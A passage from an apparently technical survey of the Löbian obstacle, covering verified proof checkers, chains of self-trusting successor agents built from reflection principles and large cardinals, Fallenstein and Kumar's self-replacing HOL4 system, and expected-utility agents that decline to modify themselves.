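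Mario Carneiro's Lean4Lean is a similar project for Lean. The version of the paper published in 2026 presents a checker written in Lean that can check all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, and takes 20 to 50 percent longer than the original checker. The theory the checker implements has no axiom of choice, but Lean's users normally add one, and choice implies excluded middle. Carneiro has verified parts of the checker, and the work uncovered a soundness bug in Lean's original checker that has since been fixed.

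Lean4Lean cannot assume normalization, because Thierry Coquand and Andreas Abel found a well-typed Lean program whose computation never ends. This does not make Lean inconsistent, since the consistency proof does not rely on termination. Carneiro's checker instead uses fuel, which means it stops with an error after 1,000 nested calls of certain kinds. This limit is high enough for Mathlib, but the checker could fail to accept a correct proof that exceeds it.

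The largest remaining gap is the theory of inductive types, which covers types such as numbers and lists. Carneiro also relies on an unproved conjecture that any two types of the same expression are equal under Lean's rules. He had published a proof, but one of its lemmas was wrong. The consistency result still holds because it has another proof. That proof shows that Lean is consistent if ZFC is consistent with any finite number of inaccessible cardinals, so trust in Lean again depends on a stronger theory.

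A verified checker makes □A more reliable for M. If it accepts a file as a proof of A, then A has a derivation under the stated rules. Weaver's set-up already assumed this, so M still needs □A → A.

With the normalization axiom, M can prove that Rocq's type theory is consistent. It can therefore trust any claim of the form ∀n F(n) = 0, with F computable, that a successor proves in that theory. But the successor has to reason without the axiom that M uses.

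M could also avoid the problem by expanding every argument into basic steps and checking them all. Harrison (1995), in *Metatheory and Reflection in Theorem Proving*, compared this approach with proving a new proof procedure correct and then running it without expanding its results. He doubted that the second approach was necessary in practice. At the time, nobody had given a convincing natural example of a problem that a program can solve quickly but whose full proof is too long to produce. The earlier sentence with an enormous shortest proof is an artificial example.

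### What machine checking adds

Formalization has exposed mistakes in this area, including Carneiro's faulty lemma and the bug in Lean's checker. Carneiro's argument needed a bound of max(i, j) on the level of a combined expression, but the true bound was i + j, and a careful reader can miss this kind of mistake. The MetaRocq project also found a bug in Rocq while proving that removing unused assumptions does not affect a program's type.

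A machine-checked proof also shows which logic it uses. Russell O'Connor gave a constructive proof of the first incompleteness theorem, in Rosser's stronger form, in *Essential Incompleteness of Arithmetic Verified by Coq* (2005). A constructive agent can therefore accept that theorem without accepting excluded middle. In June 2025, Bailitis and colleagues knew of only one machine-checked proof of the second incompleteness theorem, Paulson's from 2015.

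A proof assistant can list every axiom that a theorem depends on, so M's designers can see that MetaRocq assumes normalization, but it cannot check whether that axiom is true. If someone copied the axiom into Lean4Lean, the Coquand–Abel program would be a counterexample to it, but Lean would still accept every proof that used it.

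## Chains of successors

To approve a successor M′, M has to show in advance that whatever M′ proves about its own actions will be true. M can do this if M′ reasons in a suitably weaker theory, but M′ may also build a successor, and so may the agent after that.

### How strength runs out

Let T<sub>0</sub> be PA, let T<sub>1</sub> be PA plus uniform reflection for PA ("for every x, if PA proves A(x), then A(x)"), and let T<sub>2</sub> be T<sub>1</sub> plus uniform reflection for T<sub>1</sub>. Agent M<sub>1</sub> reasons in T<sub>2</sub>, M<sub>2</sub> in T<sub>1</sub> and M<sub>3</sub> in T<sub>0</sub>. M<sub>1</sub> can approve M<sub>2</sub> because T<sub>2</sub> proves that the theorems of T<sub>1</sub> are true, and M<sub>2</sub> can approve M<sub>3</sub> in the same way. M<sub>3</sub> has only PA, so it can approve a successor that uses finitely many of PA's axioms, but not one that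 uses all of them.

Later agents in the chain can also prove fewer actions permissible. Suppose an alarm rings if a search through all PA proofs ever finds a proof of 0 = 1, and an action is permitted only if the alarm will never ring. M<sub>1</sub> and M<sub>2</sub> can prove that it will never ring, but M<sub>3</sub> cannot, because that would amount to proving the consistency of PA. If we replace PA with HA throughout, the chain has the same length and M<sub>3</sub> still cannot prove that the action is permitted.

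### Starting from a higher stage

Designers can start the chain from a stronger theory. They can continue the sequence through T<sub>3</sub>, T<sub>4</sub> and so on, combine all of these into a theory T<sub>ω</sub>, add reflection for T<sub>ω</sub> to get T<sub>ω+1</sub>, and keep going. The indices are ordinals, which extend counting past all the natural numbers. An agent that reasons in T<sub>ω</sub> can approve a successor in T<sub>1000</sub>, which leaves room for a thousand more hand-overs, but choosing that theory fixes the limit. Starting from a larger ordinal lets the agents put off setting such a limit. The chain still ends, because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

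Going up the stages looks more promising, because Feferman showed that repeating uniform reflection over PA eventually proves every true sentence of arithmetic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Proof Theory*, a stage below ω<sup>ω<sup>ω+1</sup></sup> is always enough. *Feferman's completeness theorem* (Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger, 2025) gives two new proofs of this result and determines exactly how far the repetition must go.

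Feferman's theorem is less useful to an agent than it sounds. A theory refers to an infinite ordinal through a program that describes it, and Feferman used Alan Turing's technique for hiding information in the choice of program. One can write a program that describes a genuine ordinal only if a particular sentence is true, so an agent that trusts the program has already assumed the sentence. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) notes that finding a path through the programs that yields all the truths is harder than identifying the truths.

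Albert Dragalin extended Feferman's theorem to HA, and Frittaion gives a new proof by modifying a classical argument of Michael Rathjen's that does not carry over directly. Every stage over HA that belongs to a genuine ordinal stays constructive. Each is realizable, so none proves that for every program x there is a time after which the valve never moves, whereas PA proves this at stage 0. Damnjanovic (1998), in *Strictly Primitive Recursive Realizability, II*, showed that for a fragment of intuitionistic arithmetic, among sentences with all their quantifiers at the front, repeated reflection proves exactly those whose "exists" claims can be met by primitive recursive functions, functions computed by loops with limits fixed in advance.

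So HA and PA reach different theorems this way, but neither gives M a better successor. An agent at any stage can approve agents at lower stages, but it has to accept a new axiom to move up.

### Countdowns that never reach zero

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff presented two infinite chains of agents in 2013. In Weaver's description, each agent can justify activating the next, and none falls below a fixed level of deductive strength. He calls the chains clever but says they have a "nonstandard flavor".

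One of them, in outline, counts down from a number that probably does not exist. Let P<sub>0</sub> be PA, and let P<sub>k+1</sub> be PA plus "P<sub>k</sub> is consistent". The agent M<sub>n</sub> reasons in a theory D<sub>n</sub>, which is PA plus this axiom:

*If x is the smallest number that codes a proof of 0 = 1 in the set theory ZF, then P<sub>x−n</sub> is consistent.*

D<sub>n</sub> proves that D<sub>n+1</sub> is consistent, by considering two cases:

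1. Suppose ZF is consistent. ZF proves that every P<sub>k</sub> is consistent, so it proves the axioms of D<sub>n+1</sub>. D<sub>n+1</sub> is therefore consistent too.
2. Suppose ZF is inconsistent, and x codes the first contradiction. D<sub>n</sub> can check the numbers up to n, so it knows that x is larger than n. By its axiom, P<sub>x−n</sub> is consistent. But P<sub>x−n</sub> can verify that x codes the first contradiction, and it contains the claim that P<sub>x−n−1</sub> is consistent. It therefore proves the axiom of D<sub>n+1</sub>, which must be consistent.

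If ZF is consistent, there is no x, and the countdown never ends. Each agent can trust its successor's claims of the form ∀n F(n) = 0, since a consistent extension of PA proves no false ones. The same argument works over HA. It splits into cases on an undecidable question, which intuitionistic logic allows here because the conclusion is a negation ("no number codes a contradiction").

The other construction, parametric polymorphism, is due to Benja Fallenstein. All its agents use one theory V, which is PA plus a new constant κ and, for every formula A, the axiom

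*If κ > 0 and V proves A(κ), then A(κ − 1).*

This is reflection with a small loss. The axioms are true whichever natural number κ stands for. If κ is 0, they hold trivially. If they hold when κ is n, then everything V proves is true of n, so they also hold when κ is n + 1.

Suppose each agent may act once V proves that its action keeps the ship safe for κ steps. M wants to activate M′, which has the same rule. When M′ acts, V has proved that the action is safe for κ steps, so M can conclude that the action is safe for κ − 1 steps. The hand-over adds one safe step, which makes κ in total, so M may activate M′. Both agents use the same theory and rule, so the chain can continue forever.

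However, V cannot prove that κ is greater than 0. If it could, it would prove □A → A for every A that does not mention κ, and would be inconsistent by Löb's theorem. M therefore proves that the ship is safe for κ steps, but cannot prove that κ is even one. M's designers can conclude that the ship is safe for any number of steps, because they know that V's theorems hold for every value of κ. The designers thus supply the trust in V that M lacks. None of this uses excluded middle either, and HA could replace PA.

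### Why full trust has to run out

Both constructions unavoidably pass on less than full trust. In *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis*, Pakhomov and Walsh (2018) studied why familiar theories never form infinite descending chains. If each theory only has to prove that the next is consistent, such chains exist, but they consist of artificial theories. Pakhomov and Walsh then required each theory to prove a form of reflection about the next, for claims about all sets of numbers. No infinite chain of theories that are sound for such claims meets this requirement.

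*Reflection ranks via infinitary derivations* (2021) recounts a short proof that uses Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. One can adapt it to constructive agents. Call a program *good* if it lists theories T<sub>0</sub>, T<sub>1</sub>, T<sub>2</sub> and so on, all extending HA, and each theory proves uniform reflection for the next. Let D be the sentence "there is a good program whose first theory proves no false sentence of the form 'program i is not good'". HA + D can reason as follows:

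1. Let e be such a program. Since e is good, T<sub>0</sub> does not prove that it isn't. So T<sub>0</sub> plus "e is good" is consistent.
2. T<sub>0</sub> proves uniform reflection for T<sub>1</sub>. It therefore proves that T<sub>1</sub> also proves no false sentence of the form "program i is not good".
3. If e is good, so is the program that skips T<sub>0</sub> and lists T<sub>1</sub>, T<sub>2</sub> and so on. So T<sub>0</sub> plus "e is good" proves D.
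4. That theory is consistent and contains HA + D, so HA + D is consistent.

HA + D proves its own consistency, so it is inconsistent, and HA refutes D. Therefore, if the theories in a chain are sound and a program can list them, full trust must end after finitely many steps. The argument does not use excluded middle, and it applies to HA and every theory that extends it.

### Weaver's chain

Weaver built a third infinite chain with his assertibility predicate. He starts with a theory S that can describe the agents' actions, and adds constants κ<sub>1</sub>, κ<sub>2</sub>, κ<sub>3</sub> and so on, with the axiom κ<sub>i</sub> = κ<sub>i+1</sub> + 1 for each i. The extended theory is consistent if S is, because a proof uses only finitely many axioms, and any finite number of the new ones can be satisfied by setting the last constant to 0 and counting back up. But no natural numbers satisfy all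 of the new axioms, because the constants would have to decrease forever.

He then adds As and its laws to get a system, here called U, in which every agent reasons. Let Γ be "the goal is achieved", and write As<sup>k</sup>(Γ) for Γ preceded by k copies of As. Agent M<sub>i</sub> may take an action once U proves that taking it implies As<sup>κ<sub>i</sub></sup>(Γ). In Weaver's terms, the goal is then assertible to degree κ<sub>i</sub>.

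M<sub>1</sub> wants to activate M<sub>2</sub>. Weaver assumes that M<sub>1</sub> can prove two facts about the design of M<sub>2</sub>:

- *Rule*: whenever M<sub>2</sub> takes an action n, U proves "if M<sub>2</sub> takes action n, then As<sup>κ<sub>2</sub></sup>(Γ)".
- *Activity*: if M<sub>1</sub> activates M<sub>2</sub>, then M<sub>2</sub> takes some action.

Activity is easy to prove if M<sub>2</sub> has a brute-force method to fall back on. M<sub>1</sub> can then derive its licence:

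| Step | What M<sub>1</sub> derives, supposing it activates M<sub>2</sub> | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | M<sub>2</sub> takes some action n | activity |
| 2 | U proves "if M<sub>2</sub> takes action n, then As<sup>κ<sub>2</sub></sup>(Γ)" | rule |
| 3 | As(if M<sub>2</sub> takes action n, then As<sup>κ<sub>2</sub></sup>(Γ)) | every theorem of U is assertible |
| 4 | As(M<sub>2</sub> takes action n) | capture, from step 1 |
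| 5 | As(As<sup>κ<sub>2</sub></sup>(Γ)) | the law for "if", from steps 3 and 4 |
| 6 | As<sup>κ<sub>1</sub></sup>(Γ) | κ<sub>1</sub> = κ<sub>2</sub> + 1 |

M<sub>1</sub> may therefore activate M<sub>2</sub>, M<sub>2</sub> may activate M<sub>3</sub> by the same argument, and so on. Each hand-over uses one copy of As, and the constants ensure that the copies never run out. The rules seem to get stricter along the chain, but Weaver considers them effectively equivalent because the constants have no definite values. He suggests thinking of κ<sub>1</sub> as some very large unspecified number.

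The chain does not fit Weaver's licensing rule, under which As(A) permits whatever A permits. If M<sub>2</sub> could also act on As(A), the table would give M<sub>1</sub> one As too many. Weaver mentions infinite degrees of assertibility as a possible fix but does not develop them.

Like κ in Fallenstein's classical theory, the constants absorb a small loss at each hand-over. Intuitionistic logic keeps U from proving that every sentence is assertible, as it does in Weaver's original system, but it doesn't produce the infinite chain.

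It is also unclear how much the licence is worth. Weaver's safety theorem is that M never proves As<sup>k</sup>(A) for a false arithmetical sentence A. He assumes that a version of it holds for U, but his proof for the original system does not carry over as it stands, because it gives every numerical term an ordinary number as its value, and no ordinary numbers satisfy all the axioms for the constants.

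For example, suppose the goal is that the ship lifts off at some time. Each agent first looks for a licence to activate the next one, and launches the ship itself if it finds none before a deadline. M<sub>1</sub> can prove that M<sub>2</sub> will do one or the other, so it derives its licence from the table and activates M<sub>2</sub>. If the deadlines are late enough, M<sub>2</sub> and every later agent do the same, and the ship never lifts off even though they all follow their rules. Fallenstein's rule avoids this because it covers safety for a number of steps, which an agent can't achieve by leaving the work to another agent.

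### A self-replacing system in HOL4

In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, Fallenstein and Kumar implemented a related method in HOL4, a proof assistant for classical higher-order logic. Their example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with an updated version. Verifying the part that checks and installs updates once is enough if that part never changes. But if updates may change it too, each version has to trust proofs about versions that will install further versions.

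Fallenstein and Kumar start with a single use of reflection. HOL4 contains a formal description of its own logic, called "inner HOL", and an earlier project had proved that every theorem of inner HOL is true in all models. To get a model of inner HOL inside HOL4, Fallenstein and Kumar assume that there is a strongly inaccessible cardinal, an infinite size that cannot be reached from smaller sizes by taking power sets or by combining fewer sets that are each smaller. They then use about 1,800 lines of code to prove, for a given sentence A, that A has the same meaning in the model as outside it. So if inner HOL proves A, then A is true.

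This cannot be repeated as it stands, because proofs in inner HOL may not use the assumption about the cardinal. With n + 1 inaccessible cardinals of increasing size, one can trust proofs that assume n of them, so each successor in the chain must again assume fewer cardinals than its predecessor.

*Model polymorphism* turns the number of cardinals into a variable. Let LCA(t) be the assumption that there are t nested inaccessible cardinals, and let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, together with any updates it permits, behaves safely for t updates. The system installs v only after it receives a proof of

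*for every t, if LCA(t), then Safe(t, v).*

Fallenstein and Kumar's reflection principle states that if inner HOL proves this sentence, then LCA(t + 1) implies Safe(t, v) for every t. The initial version v<sub>0</sub> can then meet its own requirement:

1. Check directly that v<sub>0</sub> behaves safely before any update. This is Safe(0, v<sub>0</sub>).
2. For t + 1 updates, assume LCA(t + 1). Any version v that v<sub>0</sub> installs comes with the required proof, so the reflection principle gives Safe(t, v).
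3. Since this holds for every such v, Safe(t + 1, v<sub>0</sub>) holds.

The loss of one cardinal and the loss of one update cancel out. An updated version can use the same principle in its own proof, so the requirement does not weaken from one version to the next. Unlike Weaver's constants, t ranges over ordinary numbers, so the claim has a definite meaning.

Concluding that v<sub>0</sub> is safe for any number of updates still requires assuming LCA(t) for every t. Fallenstein and Kumar note that LCA(t) holds for every t in a model built from a Mahlo cardinal, which is an inaccessible cardinal with as many inaccessible cardinals below it as its own size. Set theorists often assume that Mahlo cardinals exist, but this assumption is far stronger than anything an agent needs for arithmetic. Fallenstein and Kumar left building a working self-modifying system to future work.

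They compare their method with Milawa, a theorem prover that can replace its whole proof checker. Milawa requires a proof that the old checker could already prove everything the new one accepts. This allows a faster successor without assuming large cardinals, but not one that proves new theorems.

HOL4 has excluded middle and the axiom of choice, so a classical agent can have a chain of equally capable successors. The large cardinals and the modified goal of safety for t updates together make the chain possible.

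### Belief without introspection

Another approach is to change what trust requires of an agent. Ahrenbach treats belief as something other than provability. Standard logics of belief include two principles that clash for an agent that can form self-referential sentences. The first is that an agent never believes a contradiction. The second, positive introspection, is that if an agent believes A, it believes that it believes A. For such an agent, positive introspection leads to Löb's theorem, which implies that if the agent believes it is consistent, it also believes a contradiction.

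Ahrenbach keeps consistency but replaces positive introspection with the requirement that if an agent believes A, its beliefs must be compatible with its knowing A. The stronger requirement that the agent believe it knows A would restore positive introspection. He gives a small model in which Löb's theorem fails for belief, so an agent can believe that its belief in A would be correct without believing A.

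The repair doesn't fix the logic of knowledge. Ahrenbach keeps the axiom that whatever an agent knows is true, and the rule that the agent knows every theorem. By Weaver's argument against release, these two principles lead to a contradiction even without positive introspection if the agent can form the sentence "the agent does not know this sentence". Agents that can form such sentences therefore need a weaker logic of knowledge too, and Ahrenbach says realistic agents can form them.

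M could not use the logic of belief for its proofs either. HA proves positive introspection for provability, □A → □□A (internal necessitation), so M's designers cannot remove it by choosing different axioms for □. They would have to base M's actions on beliefs that do not come from proof alone, and then explain when such beliefs justify an action. Ahrenbach's logics are classical, so they avoid Löb's theorem by replacing proof with belief rather than by using intuitionistic logic.

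### Soundness as a belief outside the theory

Under another proposal, M keeps its theory unchanged and doesn't need to prove the reflection schema. Any agent that applies its theorems to the world already assumes they are true of it. This assumption is about how the symbols relate to the world, so it doesn't belong among the theory's axioms. M can apply the same assumption to a proof from any source, including its successor.

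If this assumption has no effect on M's decisions, M behaves as before and cannot approve M′. If it does affect them, M is in effect using a stronger theory, S plus reflection for S. M can then trust a successor that uses only S, but not one that makes the same extra assumption.

Defenders can answer that M′ only has to supply proofs in S, whatever else it assumes. This works well when M′ is an assistant, and it amounts to the wider licensing rule, which accepts □A as a permit. But if M′ hands over to another successor, it has to use the extra assumption itself, and M has no grounds to approve that.

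### Agents that maximize expected utility

Demski and colleagues drop the proof requirement. Their agents choose the action with the highest expected utility, and an agent trusts its later self if it does not prefer to modify that self. Demski and colleagues cite Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning.

Demski and colleagues study updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses the response it would have wanted to commit to before making its observations. If the agent chooses a complete policy for all observations at once, trust follows almost immediately, assuming only that utility depends on how the agent behaves and not on whether it modified itself to behave that way. But such an agent has already worked out everything its later self will do. They find this unsatisfying because a successor is useful only if it does some thinking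 the first agent has not done.

They therefore turn to an agent that makes each choice separately. Such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it has to press a button twice without remembering its first choice, and it gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other choice to be red, it presses red. To rule out such cases and still leave the later choices unknown, the main theorem makes five assumptions:

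| Assumption | Content |
|---|---|
| Limited self-modification | A self-modifying action changes the response to exactly one other observation, and the new response is not itself a self-modification |
| Fine-grained fairness | Forcing a response has the same expected utility as having that response anyway |
| Faith in joint argmax | The agent expects at least as much from "my other response will be the best one" as from being told which response that is |
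| Action coordination | The agent is certain that the response that looks best on its own is also best in combination with its other choice |
| Knowledge of decision procedure | The agent is certain that it maximizes expected utility, but need not know which action this leads to |

The proof compares a self-modifying action with the alternatives. Fairness implies that forcing a response is worth no more than already having it, and so no more than having the best possible response. Faith in joint argmax implies that having the best possible response is worth no more than merely learning that the response will be the best one. The last two assumptions imply that the agent already expects this, so learning it adds no value. The agent therefore never strictly prefers to modify itself.

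This result is weaker than M wanted. It shows only that the agent expects no gain from changing the successor, not that the successor will achieve the goal. The theorem would still hold if the agent's beliefs were badly wrong.

Faith in joint argmax also plays much the same part as reflection did for M, since it requires the agent to trust the results of reasoning it has not yet done. Demski and colleagues call this assumption rather strong, and compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. They call their theorems mathematical sketches. They hope to replace the assumption with a theory of how an agent with limited computing power should estimate the results of its own future calculations, but have only conjectures about what conditions would be enough.

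The first assumption also excludes the case where the Löbian obstacle is hardest to overcome, a successor that modifies itself again. Demski and colleagues expect that one can relax this assumption considerably, but not completely for agents that learn from experience. Such an agent could never observe the full consequences of an endless chain of self-modifications, so it could not learn whether starting one was a good idea.
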